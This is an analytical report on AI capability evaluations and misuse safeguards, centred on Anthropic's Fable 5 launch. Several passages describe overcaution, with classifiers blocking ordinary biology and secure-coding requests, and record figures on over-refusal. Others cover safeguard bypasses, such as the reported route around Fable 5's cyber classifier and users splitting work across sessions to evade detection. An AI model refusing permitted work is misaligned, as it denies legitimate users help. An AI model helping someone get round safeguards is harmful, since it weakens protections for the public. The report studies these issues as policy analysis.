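Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system or solve a puzzle to recover a hidden piece of text, the "flag". In 2025 OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges, sorted by category (web applications, reverse engineering, binary and network exploitation, cryptography, and miscellaneous) and by difficulty (high-school, collegiate, or professional). Results sorted this way show which techniques a model has mastered and at what level, but each challenge is self-contained.

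A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must plan an attack and carry out the steps in order. One of OpenAI's ranges imitated a small online shop. ChatGPT agent and the other models tested in 2025 made little progress there without help, though they could solve some capture-the-flag challenges. They succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code. A company that tested only separate techniques would have missed the difficulty of combining them and might have restricted the models earlier than necessary.

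Other benchmarks test models on one software flaw at a time. OpenAI used one of these, CVE-Bench, named after the public register of known flaws, until Astra. By then it could no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones, and OpenAI retired it along with its capture-the-flag set. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that the industry was already redesigning how it measures these skills.

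Some of the newer tests have the same problem. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the result, because in one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another from its training. OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on that version, so memory does not explain the whole improvement.

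Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, divides its tests by how much of an attack they cover. Its *CyScenarioBench* distinguishes a single task, a sequence of steps and a whole campaign, in which the model has to choose among routes and recover from mistakes. The smallest tests, called Atomic challenges, each cover one foundational skill, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*.

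Irregular's *FrontierCyber* is at the other end, using real phones, databases and other systems with their normal defences. Irregular sets the goal and the starting point but does not plant a flaw or tell the model where to look. It sorts challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite by expected difficulty, then compares those predictions with the results.

| Suite | What one challenge requires | GPT-6 Astra solved | GPT-5.6 Sol solved |
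|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic challenges | One skill in isolation | 20 of 22 | not given |
| CyScenarioBench | A long attack with many steps | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| FrontierCyber, all levels | An attack on real software or hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite level | An attack that Irregular expects to be among the hardest | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The middle rows show that Astra can string many steps together, which the models of 2025 could not do in OpenAI's simulated shop, but that it fails most of the time when the target is a real system. These results make it doubtful that Astra has nearly mastered offensive security, as the first row alone would suggest, or that well-defended systems are safe from it, as the last row alone might suggest.

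The totals also leave out differences within each suite. On the Atomic challenges, Astra's average success rate was 100% in vulnerability research and network attack simulation but 52% in evasion. On CyScenarioBench, it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate over all attempts was 59%. The "at least once" figure is the better guide if an attacker can fail without consequences, but it overstates the risk if a defender notices failures and responds.

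A score of zero out of seven does not rule out substantial ability, because a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about once in 17 tries. The Elite label is also a prediction that can go out of date as new techniques make some attacks easier. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the suite at the same time, and judges ability from results across the suite rather than from any one challenge.

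OpenAI's own experts got a different result on hardened targets. They gave Astra a browser's source code, web access and up to 64 cooperating copies of itself, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts later found that the version it attacked lacked some of the normal protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke through the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

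Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be true, since the targets and conditions differed, but they suggest opposite conclusions about the capability that OpenAI's Critical threshold covers. A single demonstrated success counts for more here than seven failures, because the threshold concerns what a model can do under favourable conditions more than how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

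Academic tests make similar divisions. *PACEbench* separates exploiting a single flaw from handling several at once, chaining them together and getting past defences. Any such scheme leaves something out. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* excludes skills that are not unique to cybersecurity, although it acknowledges that weakness in them often holds AI systems back. A model could therefore become more dangerous by improving at something the cyber categories do not cover.

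### Chemistry

Chemistry has far fewer questions in these tests. The early version of WMDP has 412 chemistry questions, about a tenth of the total, divided among eight categories. The smallest category has 15 questions, so one lucky guess raises its score by almost seven percentage points. Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions to measure knowledge but did not try to remove that knowledge from models, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

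OpenAI was already using biology tests as its indicator for chemistry in 2025. It brought in chemistry and biosecurity experts that year, but for an exercise on designing new biological threats. SecureBio's tests also cover only biology.

The WMDP results make it possible to check, roughly, whether biology scores predict chemistry scores. Li and colleagues tested three ordinary models on both.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Difference |
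|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 44.2% | 21.3 points |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 54.4% | 21.9 points |
| GPT-4 | 81.6% | 59.7% | 21.9 points |

Among three models from 2023, those that did better in biology also did better in chemistry, by almost the same amount. The sample is small, but the pattern gives some support to OpenAI's practice because models improve in both fields as they become generally more capable.

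The relationship no longer held after the researchers applied unlearning to only two of the fields, biology and cybersecurity. Yi-34B's biology score fell to 30.9%, close to guessing, but its chemistry score fell only to 50.2%. Anyone using the biology score to estimate chemistry knowledge would have concluded that the model knew little about chemical weapons. The same could happen whenever a developer concentrates its safety training on biology. OpenAI partly guards against this by counting refusals as correct answers and by testing some versions without the usual refusals, but neither step would reveal that a model had improved at chemistry alone.

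### Harmless questions as proxies

Most biological benchmarks rely on harmless questions or tasks as proxies for hazardous ones. Li and colleagues tested whether models perform similarly on both. While writing WMDP, they had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they later tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on these privately. Both models scored about as well on the sensitive questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

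This is good evidence that the public questions track knowledge of more dangerous facts of the same kind. However, the same project produced both sets, and both were multiple choice, so the comparison cannot show whether the questions track the ability to use those facts. In cybersecurity, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines knowledge questions with attack and defence exercises, found that knowing about the field did not imply being able to attack or defend.

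SecureBio's results suggest caution in treating one test as a substitute for another, even when the two are closely related. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, scores rose by 5.8 points on the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves out overtly hazardous material, but by only 1.2 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which is more relevant to the danger. Differences in which questions each model refused may account for part of the gap. Still, a company that followed only the Virology Capabilities Test would have seen a clear advance, while the more relevant test showed almost none.

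A proxy has to meet different conditions depending on how a company uses it. OpenAI treats a pass on its troubleshooting tests as a reason for stronger safeguards. If those tests are misleading, the result is mostly unnecessary restriction. For the Critical level, OpenAI relied on failures instead, concluding that Astra did not need Critical safeguards because it failed four harmless design tests. That inference is sound only if the dangerous work requires the tested skill and is at least as hard as the test.

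The four tests involve predicting the behaviour of a virus used in gene therapy, a well-studied human protein, viruses that cannot reproduce, and viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI argues that the protein test is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it would probably be limited at the harder task of design. The argument is reasonable, but it covers only one of the obstacles OpenAI lists. A model might help with others, such as coming up with the idea or doing the laboratory work, without being good at predicting proteins.

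The cutoffs are uncertain as well. For three of the tests, OpenAI says a cutoff is difficult to set, and it based its choice partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. For the gene-therapy test, it consulted internal and external experts and describes the cutoff of 0.600 as preliminary. Astra scored 0.528 on that test, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have reversed the result. OpenAI is also retiring an earlier DNA design test that used another AI model's predictions as the correct answers. A high score on it might only have meant that a model had learned to reproduce the other model's mistakes, and OpenAI now prefers tests with results from real experiments.

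Cybersecurity evaluations rely less on proxies because evaluators can let a model attack a real browser in an isolated laboratory and then report the flaws to the browser's maker. No biology laboratory could responsibly let a model try to make a pandemic virus to find out whether it can. A company can therefore test a narrowly defined cyber skill almost exactly as defined, but even with the most finely divided biology benchmark, evaluators must judge how far success at a harmless task predicts success at a dangerous one.

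## The case for broad restrictions

Evaluators have to infer a model's dangerous biological skills from harmless tasks, so a company rarely knows exactly which requests would help an attacker. One response is to restrict far more than the known dangers. The case for doing so has four premises:

- A missed catastrophe costs far more than a blocked question.
- Harmful requests can look like ordinary research.
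- Steps that look harmless can add up to a harmful whole.
- A company can have a broad rule ready sooner than a precise one.

Anthropic relied on most of these arguments when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and they were tested in practice over the following months.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 went to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would hand some requests in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another) to a weaker model. In biology, the safeguards covered nearly the whole field. Silicon Canals quoted Anthropic calling the safeguards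 "overly conservative", and complained that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without switching to a weaker model.

The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable, so a student who asked about prions still got an answer, and probably a good one. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra can disrupt a user's work more. If they wrongly flag a task sent through the API, which other software uses to call the model, the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

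Anthropic also widened its safety margin for the launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for likely harm, truly harmful requests deserve at least 60, and the classifier can be wrong by up to 20 points. A cutoff of 60 would miss any harmful request that the classifier scores below 60. Lowering the cutoff to 40 would catch them all but also block every harmless request that scores 40 or more.

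The margin also limits what people can reach when they get around a classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that most techniques for doing this unlock only a narrow behaviour. With a wide margin, someone who gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach material that Anthropic blocked as a precaution rather than the harmful core.

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Even with so low an average, biologists could be losing almost all use of Fable 5 for their work. The figure counts both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrongful block. It also predates Anthropic's widening of its cyber classifier later that month.

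### What a blocked question costs

Anthropic's main justification was that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, whereas a false positive would frustrate a legitimate user. Whether that settles the matter depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that a request comes from someone planning an attack, and u the uplift, measured as the rise in that person's chance of success. Let L be the loss if the attack succeeds, and c the average cost of blocking a harmless request. Blocking is then worthwhile if

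p × u × L > (1 − p) × c

In a hypothetical case, one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, an answer raises the attacker's chance of success by one in 100,000, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Answering then causes 0.00001 expected deaths per request. A company that blocks 100,000 such requests would prevent one expected death and give 99,990 harmless users a weaker answer. If the weaker answer is only a small inconvenience to each of them, most people would accept the trade.

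But c may not be small. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. If one in 100,000 of the better answers would have saved a life, the block in this example causes about as many deaths as it prevents. L is also largely a guess. Assuming ten million deaths instead of 10,000 makes the case for blocking a thousand times stronger without any new evidence, and a large enough guess would justify blocking almost any science.

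Anthropic can reply that the fallback keeps c low for most people. Opus 4.8 can probably explain prions about as well as Fable 5, so the student loses almost nothing from a block. The loss is large only where Fable 5 is much better than the fallback, as in professional research.

This is a good defence of blocking everyday questions, but it also implies that the block prevents almost no harm directly. Where the weaker model is just as good, an attacker loses nothing by falling back to it either, so u is close to zero. The block is useful because it catches dangerous requests that a classifier mistakes for everyday ones. In professional research, where Fable 5 has a real advantage, the danger is high, but so is the loss to legitimate users from blocking, and the fallback does little to settle which is greater.

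OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes another way to limit what legitimate users lose under broad restrictions. Its default for the general public also errs on the side of caution, but it restricts the level of detail more than the subject. On dual-use topics such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering, the company trains its models to give high-level insight and avoid actionable steps. Students lose very little under this rule, but a laboratory scientist whose experiment has failed loses the practical steps they need most.

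### Harmful work that looks like research

If dangerous requests are hard to recognise, a classifier has to block far more requests to catch them. Anthropic argues that this is often the case in biology, because capable attackers know how to pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It also cites the US intelligence community's assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, whose staff would have the training to do this convincingly.

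The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In five biological cases, users got around regional access controls and disguised the purpose of their research. These users were working scientists, according to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Over one 30-day period, Anthropic counted about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning activity.

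Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic banned the scientists' accounts, although it could not establish whether they meant harm, because missing malicious work could have severe consequences. In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Such work can lead to vaccines, but Anthropic was worried partly because a military research institute was going to carry it out. A classifier that looked only at the biology could not have detected the military involvement.

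However, the purpose of the research in these five cases is unknown, so they can't be counted as attempted attacks. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, called them "chilling examples" of state weapons developers using AI, which goes well beyond what Anthropic concluded. Some of the secrecy may be innocent, since scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude have to hide their location to use it. Hiding the purpose of the research is more suspicious, but a scientist who expected to be wrongly blocked might do that too. Anthropic may therefore have stopped several honest researchers.

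Even if it did, the cases support the premise, because Anthropic's investigators could study whole accounts and still could not tell what the research was for. A classifier that sees a single conversation is unlikely to do better. The cases are weaker evidence about what a company should do. A broad block is one option, but if the important difference is who will do the work, the company could also check who its users are. For that reason, Weber called for giving access only to trusted researchers. But the people in these cases were real scientists, and some of them might have passed an identity check.

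Only one of the report's misuse cases, which was of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic partly credits Fable 5's safeguards for the lack of cybersecurity cases. The safeguards may well have helped, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months in question, and people who were getting what they wanted from other Claude models had little reason to try a stricter one.

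The cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable 5 sends blocked biology questions to Opus, so an attacker can still get help, but only from a weaker model. The protection a broad rule gives therefore depends partly on the weaker model's safeguards.

### Steps that add up

A classifier might misjudge a single request because it resembles research. A harder problem arises when each request is harmless by itself and only the project is dangerous. A narrow rule applied to one request at a time will correctly classify each one as harmless and let them all through.

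In OpenAI's tests of how Astra handles conversations about self-harm and violence, the difficult cases typically contain no single message that reveals the user's intent, although the whole conversation can make it clear. Anthropic found the same pattern over longer periods. Several groups developing weapons software divided their work among many sessions, which concealed its overall purpose. In a separate case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into parts.

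A narrow list can also leave unintended gaps, because its writers can include only the dangers they have thought of, and the model will help with everything else. Under a broad rule, the classifier blocks an unforeseen task until someone decides to exempt it. This is an advantage in a field where models are gaining abilities that no one has fully mapped.

Companies may need to restrict several stages of making a weapon because they do not know which one would stop an attacker. The stage that defeats a novice may be routine for a trained scientist, and an attacker who gets help with the easier stages has more time and money for the difficult one. If companies did know which stage to block, reliably blocking it should be enough, since an attacker needs every stage to succeed, and the rest could stay open to legitimate users.

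A company could instead watch for suspicious patterns of requests. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes in *Risky Business* OpenAI's finding that making a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated requests. The company would therefore have time to notice a pattern and intervene, without blocking every question that might be dangerous. Monitoring also suits the problem better than a broad rule because the evidence of harm is in the sequence of requests.

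Monitoring falls short because the model has already given some help by the time anyone intervenes. One group used Claude to develop missile guidance software. Before Anthropic banned the group, it had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that work without Claude. In another case, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform that runs on local models, and banning the account did not affect the finished product. A late intervention is more acceptable if the project still has years to go than if one more answer would complete it.

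OpenAI combines the two approaches for Astra. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cyber help and OpenAI monitors more of the user's activity. Most users therefore avoid the drawbacks of a broad rule, but the approach offers little protection against someone who has not yet raised suspicion.

Restricting the whole of one field also offers limited protection against projects that combine several. The missile group mostly wanted help with software engineering, so a block on all of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity might have left much of that work untouched. To cover every harmful combination, a company would have to restrict programming itself. The argument from combined steps is therefore more convincing for a specialised field such as virology, which most users never need, than for a skill as widely used as programming.

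Some gaps in protection have nothing to do with how hazardous skills are defined. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Even a rule against all of biology would not have blocked any of those exchanges.

### A rule that is ready sooner

Anthropic's case for a broad rule at launch rested partly on timing. A precise classifier has to learn what is in scope and what is not, apply the distinction quickly and consistently, and withstand attempts to get around it. To refine its biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, then retrained and tested the classifier. Anthropic estimated that holding Fable 5 back until its safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by weeks or months.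 It announced the narrower rule on August 7, 59 days after the launch.

A delay would have been no better for biologists, who could use Opus for biology during those 59 days whether or not Anthropic released Fable 5. Releasing it gave programmers, translators and most other users the new model in the meantime. Compared with a delay, the broad launch took almost no help away from anyone, and its main drawback was the risk that the classifier would miss something dangerous.

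Critics can fairly object that delay was not the only alternative, since Anthropic chose its launch date and could have started the detailed exceptions earlier. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic acknowledged in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that it might block some benign requests at first, but said it wanted to make the model generally available safely and as soon as it could.

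A temporary rule also risks becoming permanent. To its credit, Anthropic loosened this one within two months, but the change mainly helped people with everyday health, educational and clinical questions. Professional dual-use research stayed blocked. Further delay there may reflect the greater danger of the work, but a company may also find it easier to keep a restriction that affects a small group of specialists than one that ordinary customers are complaining about.

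### The June suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, having learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The order required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

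On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The model returned on July 1, after 19 days.

The bypass had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave less capable models the same tasks. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Fable 5 had therefore given no uplift in this instance.

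Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but other researchers could check it on the models Anthropic named. The finding covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it does not rule out a more serious bypass. Anthropic adds that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

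In one respect, the safety margin worked as Anthropic intended. The bypass gave access to routine defensive work that the company had blocked as a precaution, and exposed none of the model's unique offensive abilities. But the margin also helped cause the crisis, because getting the model to do this blocked work counted as a breach of the safeguards. Under a narrower rule, the same output might have been an ordinary answer to a customer.

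Anthropic responded by broadening the restriction. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Programmers lost some ordinary help so that Anthropic could block output that weaker models would still provide. On Anthropic's own account of the bypass, the direct gain in safety was small, and the main benefit was probably that Fable 5 could return.

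During the suspension, the blogger thezvi argued in *AI #173* that nobody can separate offensive from defensive skill this finely. He thought Anthropic could either stop trying to block such requests or take away much of Fable 5's ability to code. The new classifier was a compromise that let Fable 5 keep writing and debugging software, but with more interruptions. That is better than he predicted, though it confirms that blocking this kind of security work also blocks some ordinary programming.

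If a company widens its classifier after every reported bypass, including the trivial ones, its restrictions will tend to grow whether or not the danger does. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting a common scale for judging such reports. The current proposal has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many distinct offensive tasks it works for;
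- how easily someone could turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

Judging by Anthropic's test results, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have given officials grounds for a milder response in June, although running the tests would still have taken time.

### Delaying release instead

A company that doubts its classifiers can also withhold the model from the public until the classifiers improve. Anthropic did this before Fable 5. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months.

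In November Anthropic again delayed new advanced models, this time by pausing their general release, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei said the company's misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause is to last until the classifiers improve.

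In June Anthropic had accepted a crude classifier to release a model sooner, so the November decision marks a limit to that strategy. A ban on all of biology protects no one if users can get past the classifier that enforces it. The classifier also has to improve as models become more capable. If a new model gives attackers three times as much help as its predecessor, the classifier must let through a third as many harmful requests to keep the expected harm the same. A wider safety margin can reduce the misses, but apparently not by enough for Anthropic to repeat the June launch with a stronger model.

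Delay avoids the problem of defining hazardous skills, since nobody outside the company can use the model for any purpose, but it therefore blocks harmless uses too. In June the safeguards affected at most one session in twenty. Withholding Fable 5 would have affected every session, including the many unrelated to biology or security.

A model kept from the public can still be dangerous inside the company. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

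One company's delay also cannot stop its competitors from releasing equally capable models with weaker safeguards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing down but considers a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. CyberScoop reported that he also suggested Anthropic would not hold back alone while rivals overtook it, and that he hoped the pause would push other companies to call for a larger one. If they do not, Anthropic will probably have to release its next models with whatever classifiers it has built by then.

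## The case for narrow restrictions

Broad restrictions and delayed releases protect the public, but they also deny help to people who mean no harm. Under narrow restrictions, a company blocks an answer only if it would give someone real help in causing severe harm, and still allows answers to other questions in the field.

Doctors, teachers, vaccine makers and network defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and they far outnumber them. Research into how snake venom lowers blood pressure, which led to the drug captopril, is an easy case for a narrow rule because it has little to do with killing thousands of people. Live vaccines are a harder case because growing a pathogen is similar work whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. A company therefore has to consider the pathogen and what the model's answer adds to what the person could already find out.

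Supporters of narrow rules can also use the condition under which blocking is worthwhile, p × u × L > (1 − p) × c. If the uplift u is zero, the left side is also zero, however large the loss L. The prospect of a worse catastrophe therefore cannot justify withholding an answer that an attacker could get just as easily elsewhere.

### What Claude Opus 4's safeguards covered

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models had, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its concern was that the model might significantly help people with a basic technical background to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The new measures, which Anthropic called "narrowly focused", were meant to stop the model from assisting with extended, end-to-end work on such weapons where its help would add to what was possible without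 language models. Anthropic did not aim to block single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

Anthropic based this scope on consultations with biosecurity experts, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The experts indicated that most of the danger lay in help with long, failure-prone processes that require repeated interactions. Anthropic expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a single fact would be of little help.

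The first version was narrower still. Its classifiers covered only biological weapons, though Anthropic was considering adding others. Even within biology, the company concentrated on the worst outcomes. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that some bioweapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic was not trying to block every such misuse but to "really narrowly target the most pernicious."

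To build the classifiers, Anthropic sorted uses into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly permissible but relevant to its threat models. It then generated artificial examples of each group and trained the classifiers on them.

The resulting blocks were much broader than the stated target. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that in tests before release, the classifiers blocked all the material from an internal trial about planning an attack. They also blocked either the question or the model's answer for 64.6% of the questions in WMDP and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test, even though both benchmarks leave out the most hazardous material by design.

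Anthropic counted these blocks as good coverage of harmful biology. A virologist might see many of them as a loss of useful help, since the second benchmark is largely about fixing failed experiments. This mismatch is hard to avoid because a question about a failed experiment usually doesn't give a classifier enough information to determine whether it is part of an end-to-end weapons project.

Anthropic also argued that classifiers covering a small number of applications would be more secure because few people would have a reason to look for ways around them, especially since blocked users with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. A rule that blocks biology homework gives many harmless people a reason to look for workarounds, and some of them will share what they find.

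In return, Anthropic accepted weaker protection against attackers who need only a little guidance and attackers whose approach differs from the ones it had studied. It considered both cases less likely than the threats it had focused on, but acknowledged that it was uncertain.

A year later Anthropic blocked almost all of biology for Fable 5, partly because the model was more capable. Anthropic had designed Opus 4's safeguards around novices, but Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so it might also give uplift to trained scientists. A company that consistently blocks only uplift will therefore have to block more as its models improve, unless other tools improve at the same pace.

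### The August 2026 revision

Fable 5's launch rule was far broader than needed to address any concern about experts. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

The losses were concentrated in a few subjects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. Counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered its overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

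Anthropic spent several weeks narrowing the biology rule, which The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described as rewritten rather than removed. The company revised the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and retrained the classifier to match. It then checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful content and dual-use research while allowing more benign requests.

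The revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests and let people use Fable 5 much more freely to interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked and went to Claude Opus 5, by then the fallback model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also lists drug design as blocked and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

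Anthropic has described the 85% in two ways. In August, it was the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model, described it as the fall in how often the classifier fires on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two measures would be close only if such requests caused nearly all the fallbacks. If 300 of 1,000 fallbacks in a week came from professional research that stays blocked, cutting the other 700 by 85% would leave 405 in total, an overall fall of about 60%.

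Neither version of the figure shows how many hazardous requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, 50 of them hazardous, and the new one blocks only 150 of the same 1,000. The number of blocks would fall by 85% whether those 150 included all 50 hazardous requests or none. Anthropic's announcement gives no miss rate for either classifier and says only that the new one "would still generally trigger" on the right content.

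The missing number matters because a company can reduce fallbacks in two ways. It can improve its classifier's ability to tell harmless requests from hazardous ones, which can reduce both kinds of mistake. Or it can keep the same ability and require stronger evidence of danger before blocking, which lets more hazardous requests through. Anthropic said that its classifier had become better at subtle distinctions and that the company had moved the boundary, but outsiders cannot work out how much each change contributed. Anthropic published coverage figures for Opus 4, so it can evidently release such numbers without revealing anything dangerous.

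As of September 2026, Anthropic's help page also lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. The company defines a false positive as a block on content outside the rule's scope. Drug design is within that scope, so denying a chemist nearly all of Fable 5's help with a cancer drug may not count toward the rate.

### Flaws that other models can find

Anthropic's cybersecurity rules account for uplift by treating the discovery of a flaw as high-risk only if other widely available models cannot easily find it. Anthropic based this distinction on security professionals' long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers from reports of what needs fixing. If many models can find a flaw, keeping Fable 5 from finding it mainly delays the repair. However, Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits even for known flaws, because attackers can sometimes build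 an exploit from a public report or a security patch.

Where to draw the line depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic makes the same comparison in its draft scale for rating bypasses of a model's safeguards, using the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards that month and the model had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, Anthropic would treat the bypass as serious. If the model finds the same flaw today, the bypass gets the lowest rating on the scale of 0 to 4, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the model adds no capability.

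For biology, Anthropic's Opus 4 safeguards report measured added harm against the tools attackers had in 2023. Because this baseline was fixed, better rival models would not by themselves loosen the rule.

Defenders can usually respond faster to a software flaw than to a new pathogen, which is a reason to treat the two fields differently. Once someone reports a flaw, the software's maker can often fix it for everyone, and further discoveries of the same flaw then do little damage. There is no equivalent fix for a new pathogen, and vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute than most software updates.

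A moving baseline still does not settle what "available" means. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable cyber results with a much smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and directs its work. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who wrote it, thinks Fable 5 stands out less for raw ability than for how little expertise its users need. If he is right, Fable 5 may give no uplift to a specialist who can build a good harness but a lot to someone who cannot. Anthropic's rule compares models, so it does not specify which of these two users should count.

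The rule is also hard to apply to unexamined code, because a classifier cannot determine whether a rival model would find a flaw that nobody has found yet. Anthropic partly addresses this by using difficulty as a proxy, and aims to block the discovery of very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify.

Schneier goes further, arguing that a ban can at best delay the problem because he expects other leading companies to be no more than a few months behind and open models less than a year. A delay still helps the case for restrictions, since defenders can use a few months to repair software before attackers get the same abilities. Schneier grants that a delay could be useful but doubts that the world has any means of using it well.

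In September Anthropic began allowing its newer model, Fable 5.1, to look for software vulnerabilities. It presented the change as support for defensive work, and expected the cyber safeguards to interrupt programmers using its Claude Code tool about 60% less per session. Requests for penetration testing, generating exploits or scanning compiled programs still go to a weaker model.

### Complaints from security researchers and biologists

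Security researchers had objected to Fable 5's safeguards from the start. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force as saying that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo complained that the safeguards treated good software engineering as security work and downgraded users who asked for secure code. AIChief also quoted him as finding this understandable at such an early stage. Anthropic's own list, published the following month, includes secure coding among the benign uses. He and the company therefore agree about where the line should be on this point, and the researchers' complaint is about the classifier's accuracy.

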